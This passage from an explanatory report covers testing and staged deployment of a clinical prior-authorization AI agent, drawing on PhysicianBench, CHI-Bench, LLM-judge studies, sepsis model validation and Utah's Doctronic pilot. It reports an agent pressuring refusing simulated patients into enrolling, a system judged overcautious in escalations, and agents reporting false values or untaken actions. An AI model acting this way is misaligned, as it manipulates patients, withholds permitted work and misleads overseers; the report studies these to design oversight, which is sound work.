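The published figures also make it possible to estimate how the tasks were divided. GPT-5.5 passed 139 of its 300 runs. The 28 tasks it solved every time account for 84 of those passes, which leaves 55 for the other 72 tasks. PhysicianBench also reports a pass@3 of 57.4%, the chance that at least one of three runs succeeds. A simple count of 100 tasks could not produce a fraction, so the researchers probably calculated this chance from each task's success rate, as 1 − (1 − c/3)^3 for a task with c passes. Only one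 division of the tasks then fits all three scores:

| Passes in three runs | GPT-5.5's tasks, reconstructed | Expected if all tasks were equally difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 28 | 10 |
| Two | 21 | 35 |
| One | 13 | 40 |
| None | 38 | 15 |

CHI-Bench's prior-authorization tasks show the same pattern. GPT-5.5 had a pass@1 of 29.3% on these 25 tasks. If they were all equally difficult, its expected pass^3 would be 2.5%, or less than one task. It solved four tasks in all three runs, six in one or two runs, and 15 in none. Across all 75 CHI-Bench tasks, the best pass^3 was 18.7%, from Claude Opus 4.6.

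The invented hospital will normally run each request only once, so pass@1 is closer to the success rate its staff would see. Pass^3 shows whether the failures are predictable. Suppose the agent would complete 184 of the 400 daily requests (46%) correctly. If the failures are scattered at random, staff have to check all 400 requests to find them. If they are concentrated in, say, chemotherapy and spinal surgery, the hospital can send those requests to staff and consider letting the agent handle routine imaging unattended.

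For this reason, an average score alone isn't enough to rule an agent out or to approve it for every task. The hospital should ask for the results of every run of each task and look for what the tasks the agent handles dependably have in common. Broad categories such as medical specialty may not be enough to identify those tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 59.0% in endocrinology and 29.2% in nephrology and urology, but the second figure is based on eight tasks.

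Three successful runs are also weak evidence that a task is safe to automate. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time will pass all three runs 51% of the time, so a hospital that picks the tasks with perfect records will include some that the agent passed by luck. It should retest the tasks it picks with new cases, because a benchmark repeats the same task with the same chart. An agent could handle one back-pain patient correctly three times and still misread the next patient's letter.

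### How graders miss errors

Benchmark scores also depend on the grader. Many tests use a second language model, called a judge, to decide whether the agent's work was correct. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested such judges by planting errors for them to find.

Ghafouri started with 193 correct solutions to MedAgentBench tasks, most of them from real agent runs. She then made 416 faulty copies, each with a single error drawn from eight types, such as another patient's record number or a dose ten times too high. Six open-weight models judged each version separately, without being told whether it was correct.

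A judge can catch many errors by flagging almost everything, so Ghafouri subtracted the share of correct trajectories a judge flagged from the share of faulty ones it flagged. A perfect judge would score 1, and a judge that guessed would score about 0.

Many of the planted errors did not change the agent's final answer. Judges that saw only that answer scored −0.01 on these errors and flagged 56% of the correct trajectories. They could not have done better, because the faulty and correct versions looked identical to them. When they also saw the agent's tool calls and the record system's replies, their score rose to 0.81. Adding the agent's written reasoning did not help overall and made judges worse at noticing when the agent reported a false value.

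MedAgentBench's own grader, ordinary software with an answer key, had a different weakness. Ghafouri deleted from 38 trajectories a laboratory check that the agent should have made before placing an order. The grader accepted all 38 because the order was still right. The table shows the share of planted errors caught by this grader, a separate rule-based checker and a majority of the six judges.

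| Planted error | Benchmark's grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Decision that contradicts a laboratory result | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| False value reported | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| Action reported but never taken | 100% | 100% | 90% |
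| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The grader has the highest overall result, but a hospital cannot use it on live requests because those have no answer key. The hospital can use the checker and the judges' majority vote, which together caught 97% of the errors because each found most of what the other missed.

The 97% figure is probably higher than a hospital would see. Ghafouri chose the types of error and also designed the checker, which looks for several of them directly. The tasks were short, and each faulty trajectory contained only one error. The study also cannot show how often the checker would raise false alarms, because every trajectory Ghafouri used as a correct version had already passed the checker.

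Even a good judge produces many false alarms when errors are rare. Ghafouri estimates that if 1% of trajectories were faulty, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be real. For the invented agent, with four false requests among 400, the judge would issue about 14 warnings a day, three or four of them real. The judge would still be useful, because one employee could check all the warnings in an hour and a half.

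The most important error for this agent is a false value, such as "six weeks" in place of "five weeks". A majority of judges caught only 35% of such errors. In nine of 40 explanations that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge noted that the value contradicted the record and still called the trajectory safe. Code that compares the value with the record would be more dependable wherever the hospital can write it.

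MedGemma, a medical model, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses when used as a judge, while Gemma 3, a general model of the same size, caught all nine.

Skipped checks were much rarer in ordinary runs than in the experiment. The checker flagged nine (1.5%) of the 587 unaltered runs that the benchmark's grader had accepted. In each, the agent had correctly decided that no order was needed but had never looked up the laboratory result that would justify the decision. Skipped checks therefore probably don't inflate MedAgentBench scores much, but an agent that decides without checking may be wrong about the next patient.

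A judge may also favor agents built on a related model. A Claude model graded the original CHI-Bench results. When Chen and colleagues had another company's model, GLM-5.2, grade them again, the leading Claude agent fell from 28.0% to 21.8% while GPT-5.5 stayed at 20.9%, which cut Claude's lead from about seven points to one. The Claude judge may have favored the Claude agent, but GLM-5.2 also lowered the score of an agent that ran on its own predecessor, so it may just be stricter. A healthcare worker who reviewed nine of the leading agent's runs agreed with the Claude judge on eight, but nine runs are too few to show whether that judge was biased. Ghafouri found no favoritism once she accounted for the types of error each judge had seen.

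A peer reviewer raised the same objection to a study of MIRA, an agent that worked through 574 emergency cases in a simulated record. The study, which *Nature* published in June 2026, also compared MIRA with physicians. AI judges based on GPT-4o had produced the main scores, and the agent used a model from the same family. People had checked only the judge that graded diagnoses. The reviewer asked for certified clinicians to regrade 10% to 20% of the cases on medication, procedures and adherence to guidelines. A hospital could ask a vendor for a similar check before relying on scores from an AI judge.

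### What the tests leave out

Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026) argue in *How to benchmark medical AI agents* that benchmarks should assess the safety of the process and the use of resources as well as the final output. Tests with checkpoints are a step in that direction. But even a perfectly graded benchmark would not show how an agent would perform with a particular hospital's records, rules and staff.

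The most obvious gap is in the records. PhysicianBench uses charts from one health system and gives them to the agent as orderly FHIR data. *SimEHR*, a simulated EHR from HealthRex, the same Stanford group, is an attempt to make such tests more realistic. The group points out that most evaluations do not test whether an agent can find the right tab, read scanned reports, notice a result that nobody flagged, or sign an order instead of leaving it as a draft. It plans a version of PhysicianBench that runs in SimEHR, but that version will still not contain the invented hospital's duplicate charts or the handwriting in one clinic's letters. Only tests on the hospital's own data, such as a silent trial, can cover those.

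Local policy is just as hard to transfer. When Chen and colleagues took the operating procedures out of CHI-Bench's handbook, GPT-5.5's success at reviewing requests for an insurer fell from 32.0% to 17.3%. An agent's score can depend heavily on the quality of the written rules it receives. The invented hospital has different insurers and its own rule for holding doubtful requests. Scale AI's *CliniCARE-Bench*, another test of agents on patient records, recommends testing a model against the organization's own workflows to find the work it can do reliably.

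Benchmarks also tend to count all failures equally. PhysicianBench fails an agent for a missing follow-up date just as it does for a dangerous prescription. In CHI-Bench, GPT-5.5 sometimes refused to submit a request because it was uncertain. The test counted this as a failure, although a hospital might prefer a refusal to a guess. Suppose agent A completes 90% of the 400 requests correctly and passes the other 40 to staff, while agent B completes 95% correctly and makes a false statement in the other 20. A benchmark would rank B higher. The hospital should choose A, even though staff would need about 13 hours a day to complete the 40 requests by hand, because B would send 20 false statements to insurers every day.

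An agent can cause harm by completing a task. In 337 failed CHI-Bench runs, a simulated patient refused a care program, and the agent kept rephrasing the offer until the patient agreed. A test that measured only enrollment would have counted these runs as successes.

The scores also leave out the work that an agent creates for staff. Suppose the invented agent completes 70% of its 400 requests correctly. If it recognizes the other 120 and hands them over, staff need 40 hours to do them by hand, at 20 minutes each. If it doesn't recognize them, staff must first spend 33 hours checking all 400, which brings the total to 73 hours. Its pass@1 would be the same in both cases. Running costs also vary by model. In CHI-Bench, an average attempt cost $1.29 with GPT-5.5 and $9.91 with Claude Opus 4.7. At those rates, 400 requests a day would cost about $500 or $4,000.

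Finally, these tests show little about whether an agent can notice and repair its own mistakes. In PhysicianBench, the agent can create orders but has no tool to change or cancel them, and the researchers delete the simulated record after each task. In CHI-Bench, the agent cannot edit a request after submitting it. The hospital can check for this ability in its own test environment by cutting the connection just after the agent submits a request, before the receipt arrives, and seeing whether the agent asks the insurer about the request or sends it again.

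## Testing in the hospital itself and releasing in stages

A good benchmark score justifies testing an agent in the hospital, but not putting it to work there. Hospitals differ in their patients, their records and the habits of their staff, so software that works well in one may do badly in another. Many hospitals learned this from a model that predicts sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), a much simpler tool than an agent.

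### One sepsis model in several hospitals

Epic released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes it gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and a high score alerts staff. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5.

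University of Michigan researchers tested a widely used sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalizations and got an AUC of only 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Staff would have had to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one case of sepsis (Malcom, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

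Epic's calculation was correct, but it had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore got credit for recognizing patients whose clinicians had already noticed the problem. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and removed scores that came after a clinician had stepped in. An agent's vendor could similarly overstate its accuracy by counting a request as correct whenever the insurer approved it, because insurers also approve requests that contain false statements.

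Epic's revised model, released in 2022, is much better than the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, and the revised model outperformed the original at every site. Its AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own 0.83 to 0.86.

Even so, each health system needed its own settings. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare had to set it at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have caught fewer cases. Only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site. The model also needs a blood count to give a reliable score in the first hour. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria in that hour without a blood count,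 so the results exclude them.

All four systems had tuned the model on their own past patients, but the differences remained. The model did worse at the two referral centers, whose patients were sicker. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes the same pattern for the original version. An agent's results can vary between hospitals for even more reasons, since they also depend on scanned letters, local rules and insurers' forms.

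### What a run of clean requests proves

Before testing the agent, the hospital has to decide how many requests to check. Suppose staff check n requests and find no serious error. If the true error rate were p, the chance of getting n clean requests in a row would be (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with that result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

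The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The result is a 95% upper bound, so the true rate could be much lower, but the test has not shown that it is.

| Clean requests | 95% upper bound | Errors this would allow at 400 requests a day | Days of full volume needed | Staff time at five minutes a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Four a day | Less than one | 25 hours |
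| 3,000 | 0.1% | Two every five days | 7.5 | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | One every 25 days | 75 | 2,500 hours |

If a vendor reports 300 requests without a serious error, there could still be four serious errors a day. Ruling out a serious error rate above one in 10,000 takes 30,000 requests without one, which would keep one employee busy for more than a year.

One error in 300 requests raises the upper bound on the error rate from 1% to about 1.6%. The hospital would then need about 470 requests in total, with no second error, to bring the bound back to 1%.

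The formula also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If hurried reviewers catch only 40% of errors and find none in 300 requests, the true error rate could still be 2.5%, or ten errors a day.

Errors that cluster are harder to rule out. If one clinic sends 1% of the requests, a random sample of 300 requests will contain about three from that clinic and has a 5% chance of containing none. The agent could misread every letter from that clinic and still pass. The hospital should therefore add cases from clinics with unusual letters, and report the results for those cases separately so that they don't distort the overall rate.

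### Setting limits by severity

One limit for all errors would be too strict for a missing attachment or too lax for a file sent to a stranger. The invented hospital could set these:

| Error | Limit | How the hospital can test it |
|---|---|---|
| A file about the wrong patient, or sent to the wrong recipient | One in 10,000 | Software compares identifiers and recipients on 30,000 requests |
| A false clinical statement, such as "six weeks" for five | 1%, half the staff's rate | Reviewers check 1,000 requests and find no more than four |
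| A missing document that the insurer asks for later | 5%, the same as the staff's rate | Staff count the insurers' requests for more information |
| An unnecessary escalation | 60 a day | Staff count the requests in the queue |

Four false statements in 1,000 is an observed rate of 0.4%, but the upper bound on the true rate is about 0.9%. A fifth false statement would raise that bound to just over 1%.

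To set these limits, the hospital needs to know how often staff make the same mistakes, which few people measure until someone proposes to replace the staff. The same reviewers should judge forms from staff and from the agent, using the same definition of an error and without knowing who prepared each form. A small audit is not enough. If reviewers found six false statements in 300 staff forms, the measured rate would be 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 4.3%. To have a good chance of distinguishing a rate of 1% from one of 2%, the hospital would need about 2,300 forms from each group.

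If the agent must be twice as accurate as staff, an agent with an error rate of 1.5% would fail, and staff would go on making false statements in 2% of requests. Some margin is still sensible, because an agent is more likely to repeat one error across many patients and nobody rereads its form before it goes out. For errors that staff can easily correct, matching the staff's rate is enough.

### Five stages, with a way in and out of each

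The hospital can gather this evidence in stages, giving the agent no authority at first and a little more at each stage. The numbers below are for the invented hospital.

| Stage | Before it starts | Before the agent moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | A contract with the vendor covers patient data; reviewers have agreed on the right answers for 1,000 past requests | No more than four false statements in the 1,000; no wrong patient or recipient in 30,000 |
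| Silent trial | The agent cannot write to the record or contact an insurer | Four weeks of live cases; fewer false statements than staff; no more than 60 escalations a day |
| Every action approved | The audit trail and the shut-off have passed their drills; reviewers have time to read each form | No more than four false statements in 1,000 requests; reviewers catch 90% of planted errors; insurers have decided nearly all the requests |
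| Sampled review | The hospital has listed what the agent may do alone and who is accountable | Three months within every limit |
| Wider authority | The new action or type of request has passed the earlier stages | No end point, because monitoring continues |

An agent that fails a stage goes back to the stage where the hospital can test the repair. For example, if reviewers approving live requests find that the agent misread a letter, the hospital should test the vendor's fix in replay before the agent handles another live case.

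**Replay** is the easiest stage to run because it puts no patient at risk and can go as fast as the model allows. Software can check the patient and recipient on 30,000 past requests within days, so the hospital doesn't have to wait 75 days for that evidence. The agent must see each chart as it was when the physician ordered the treatment, or it might find the insurer's approval letter or a later note showing how long the therapy lasted. The original sepsis model had a related flaw, because it used antibiotic orders to help predict sepsis that clinicians might already have been treating.

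Half of the 1,000 reviewed requests should come from recent, ordinary days. The rest can be difficult ones, such as those involving duplicate charts or handwritten letters, with their errors counted separately. Neither the vendor nor the hospital's developers should see any of these requests while they adjust the agent's instructions. Otherwise, the result will show only that the agent can handle cases it was prepared for.

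### What a silent trial can reveal

In a silent trial, the agent works on live cases, and the hospital records and compares its outputs without letting any take effect. Staff complete every request as usual, without seeing the agent's version. The software intercepts each form the agent completes before it reaches an insurer. Even asking an insurer whether a scan needs authorization could disclose patient data, so the agent should reuse the answer that staff received.

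Tufts Medicine, a system of three hospitals near Boston, ran the revised sepsis model this way between August and October 2024. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) covers 31,951 hospitalizations in which clinicians never saw the scores. The study used the general version of the model, without local tuning, and the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

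Judging the model by each patient's highest score, as most studies do, gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Judging every prediction separately gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. Many hospitals mute repeated alerts to spare their staff. In a simulation that muted alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC fell to 0.53, little better than guessing. An early false alert could mute a later true one.

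The trial let Tufts learn this without burdening clinicians or exposing patients to the alerts. It also shows that the hospital has to count errors by the unit of work that affects its staff and patients. For the invented agent, that unit is the whole form rather than each answer.

At 400 requests a day, four working weeks would give the invented hospital 8,000 pairs of forms, each with one from staff and one from the agent. If the two disagreed on 5% of requests, a reviewer would have 20 disagreements to settle each day, which would take about two hours. Reviewers should also check a sample of the requests on which staff and the agent agree, because both can misread a badly scanned letter.

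A silent trial can't show how insurers respond to the agent's forms or how staff behave once they rely on it. Software can also change the data that people later use to judge it. Wong and colleagues point out that sepsis alerts may prompt clinicians to order cultures and antibiotics, and their study used those orders to identify sepsis. The invented agent could create a similar loop. If it saves a form that says "six weeks of therapy" in the chart, it may find that form months later and cite it as evidence. The hospital should exclude the agent's own forms from the agent's searches before letting it write anything.

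### Approving every action: the Utah pilot

In the next stage, the agent's actions take effect only after a person approves each one. Checking all 400 requests a day would take 33 hours of staff time, so the hospital could start with 50 a day and let staff complete the rest by hand. Checking 50 would take about four hours a day, and the hospital would reach 1,000 requests in 20 working days. It should also plant errors among the forms and compare the reviewers' findings with those of the silent trial. If reviewers report a much lower error rate once they can see that the agent prepared the form, they are probably missing errors.

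Utah has tried a staged release with a system based on a language model, though the system serves patients directly rather than through a hospital. In January 2026 the state agreed to let Doctronic automate prescription renewals for 12 months (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). A patient chooses one of about 190 drugs, answers a few questions and pays $4 (Nonalgorithmic, *Who renews your prescription?*, 2026). The system may not start a patient on a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

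The evidence that persuaded Doctronic's founders came from urgent care, not prescription renewal. In the company's own study, the system matched clinicians' diagnoses in four out of five urgent-care cases and their treatment plans in 99%, Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports. Deciding whether a patient should stay on a blood-pressure drug requires other information, such as side effects since the last visit. In Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, law professor Michelle Mello criticizes the pilot because there was little information on the system's performance and no plan for an independent evaluation.

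The pilot has three phases. Physicians review the first 250 renewals before they go to a pharmacy and the next 1,000 afterward. After that, only a sample is reviewed. Accounts differ on whether these numbers apply to each group of medicines, as Nonalgorithmic reports, or to the pilot as a whole, as the pharmacy-benefit company Healthesystems reports. With ten groups, physicians would review 2,500 renewals in advance under the first account and 250 under the second. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check of only 10% of cases.

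Utah has published clearer exit criteria for a similar pilot, in which a company called Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Legion could pass with four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. The upper bounds on its true disagreement rate would then be about 3.6% and 1.6%. Those rates may be acceptable where physicians reasonably differ, but they would be far too high for dangerous renewals, so the state would need a separate limit for serious errors.

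Doctronic's early results would not meet Legion's standard. In the first five months, its system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. Counting that second review, at least one physician considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. But the second physician saw only cases the first had not approved, so this step could only raise the agreement rate. Physicians thought the system was overcautious in 31% of the cases it escalated instead of renewing.

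The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that the state has since started an independent evaluation and removed one drug from the list. It also reports that physicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. This comparison with human performance is useful, but physicians can agree with each other and still be wrong.

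About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated every reported disagreement between its system and a physician as minor-to-moderate risk at most. An outside team that attacked the system to test it found potential vulnerabilities, though the state thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

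Physicians objected to the pilot from early on. On April 20 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterward and called for an immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that in July the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Seven months after the launch, however, the pilot was still in its first phase.

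Patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to Nonalgorithmic, which used data the company gave the state. Doctronic has said there were no adverse events. Even if that is right, the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the adverse event rate at 0.5% or more, or at least one patient in 200. For most of that time a physician also had to authorize each renewal, so the record gives little information about how safe the system would be alone.

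The state had nevertheless expanded to pilots with four companies by October, and the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026). It also authorized the first AI-issued initial prescriptions, for acne, with a doctor reviewing every case (KLIF, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*, 2026). The acne pilot follows the sensible rule that a new kind of action should start with full review, whatever the results for renewals.

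### Sampled review and its workload

Once the agent has passed the stage in which staff approve every action, it can submit some requests alone. The hospital could borrow Utah's intermediate step and check the first 1,000 of these requests on the day they go out, while staff can still amend them. After that, staff would check a random sample, any requests the agent holds back, and any that an automatic checker flags.

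The checker's flags can take more time than its accuracy suggests. Let N be the number of requests, p the share that are wrong, s the share of wrong requests the checker catches, and f the share of correct requests it flags by mistake. Then:

flags per day = N × [p × s + (1 − p) × f]

Suppose 0.5% of the 400 daily requests are wrong, and the checker flags 90% of the wrong requests and 6% of the correct ones. On an average day, it flags 1.8 of the 2 wrong requests and about 24 of the 398 correct ones. Staff therefore see about 26 flags a day, of which fewer than two are real errors.

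At six minutes each, the flags take just over two and a half hours a day. An employee who already spends eight hours reviewing 60 held requests and a random sample of 20 would not have time for them. The hospital would need more staff time or a checker that raises fewer false alarms. Cutting false alarms to 3% would nearly halve the flags, to 14 a day. Improving the agent would hardly reduce this work. If only 0.1% of requests were wrong, staff would still see 24 flags a day but would find a real error only about once every three days.

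The checker would also miss one wrong request every five days. A random sample of 20 would include one of these missed requests only about once in 94 days.

False alarms can also matter in court. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a study in which 652 adults judged a radiologist who had overlooked bleeding in a patient's brain. Without AI, 56.3% favored the patient. That rose to 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed, but fell to 48.8% when they learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. A hospital whose employee dismisses a correct flag would be in a better legal position if it had measured how often the checker is wrong.

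The same article covers a draft Utah law, published on November 24, 2026, that would limit this stage. A system could take clinical actions without "meaningful review" only under a temporary agreement with the state. Review would count as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluated the specific output before it reached the patient. Checking a sample or checking afterward would not count, nor would review by a clinician with too many outputs or too little time. An agent that renewed prescriptions would clearly need the agreement, but it is unclear whether submitting a prior-authorization request would count as a clinical action.

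### Giving the agent more to do

After staying within its limits for three months, the agent might take on chemotherapy requests or send extra documents when an insurer asks for them. The hospital should add one action or type of request at a time, so that staff can tell what caused any new errors. Each addition also has to go through the earlier stages.

This makes rare requests hard to automate. If the hospital sends two requests a day for a certain drug, collecting 300 of them would take 150 days. Replay can supply more cases from earlier years, though the insurer's rules may have changed since then. For many rare requests, the hospital would do better to keep requiring a person's approval permanently, since two checks a day take only ten minutes.

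### What to monitor after release

The hospital should follow a few measures every day or week, separately for each clinic, insurer and type of request:

- the error rate in the random sample, by severity;
- the share of requests that the agent escalates and that software blocks or flags;
- denials and insurers' requests for more documents, compared with the staff's past results;
- the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, and the time they spend on each form;
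- the time between an error and its discovery.

The random sample is slow to reveal a rise in errors. Suppose 1% of unflagged requests contain an error, usually a minor one, and an update doubles that rate. With 20 checks a day, staff would find about eight errors in a month of 20 working days instead of four. If the hospital investigated whenever staff found at least eight, it would have a false alarm about one month in 20 and would notice the doubling in any given month only 55% of the time.

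Problems show up sooner in measures that cover all 400 requests. If the agent normally escalates about 60 a day, the number would rarely exceed 75 by chance, so 90 in one day is reason to investigate that afternoon. A sudden fall is just as important to investigate, because the agent may have started guessing where it used to ask for help.

### Which changes require a new test

The agent that passed the tests was a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and rules. When any of these changes, the earlier results may no longer apply, and the hospital restarts the count of clean requests for whatever the change could affect.

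| Change | Retest |
|---|---|
| A new model or model version | Replay, a silent trial, then approval of every action for 1,000 requests |
| New instructions or tools | Replay, plus a silent trial if the change affects how the agent reads evidence |
| An insurer's new criteria or questionnaire | Replay of that insurer's requests under the new rules, then approval of the next 300 |
| An EHR upgrade or new text-recognition software | Replay, plus a week of silent running |
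| A new clinic or service | Approval of all its requests until reviewers have checked 300 |

The existing version can keep working while a new one runs silently beside it. The four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study kept their old model running in the background after they switched to a new one, which let researchers compare both on the same patients. With an agent, staff need to study only the requests that the two versions handle differently. If the new version corrects 12 errors in 1,000 replayed requests and introduces five, it is more accurate overall, but the five may share a cause that would affect hundreds of patients a year.

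The contract should require notice before any model change so that the hospital knows to retest the agent. Utah's draft law would also make hospitals keep a written record of which version of each AI tool they run. The hospital can also have the agent repeat the same 50 past requests every night. If two or three answers normally differ from the previous night's and 15 suddenly do, something in the system has probably changed.

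Retesting takes weeks, so vendors and hospitals will want to exempt small updates. The FDA's guidance on medical devices offers a workable approach, which is described in *Clinical Domain*, a chapter for leaders of academic medical centers. A manufacturer can specify in advance which changes it will make, within what bounds, and what tests the changed device must pass, and then make those changes without a new submission. The hospital could list permitted changes and required tests in its contract with the vendor. A correction to an insurer's address might need only an automatic check, but a new AI model should never qualify as a small update.

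### When the agent loses its authority

*Clinical Domain* recommends that before hospitals deploy a tool, they choose what to measure, the limit for each measure and how to respond if a limit is breached. Once a hospital depends on an agent, it will find reasons to wait for more data before acting on a breach. Someone other than the manager who has to explain a backlog of 256 requests a day should decide whether eight errors in a month were bad luck.

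The invented hospital would shut off the whole agent after one confirmed disclosure to a wrong recipient. If the sample contained too many false statements, the agent would again need approval for every action, at least for the clinics or insurers concerned. The same would happen if the vendor changed the model without notice or if the audit trail had gaps, even if nobody had found an error, because the hospital could not tell whether its test results still applied.

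The hospital also has to withdraw some of the agent's authority when its own staff can't keep up with reviews. If two reviewers leave and flags wait three days, the agent is in effect working without the checks that justified its approval. The manager should then reduce the number of requests the agent may submit alone until reviewers can clear the queue each day.

To regain its authority, the agent has to pass replay on new cases of the kind it got wrong, then complete another period in which staff approve every action. If the fault was in reading one clinic's letters, the 300 error-free requests need to come from that clinic, because requests from other clinics would not show that the fault is fixed. If the clinic sends only four letters a day, collecting 300 would take 75 days, and staff may decide to keep approving that clinic's requests themselves.
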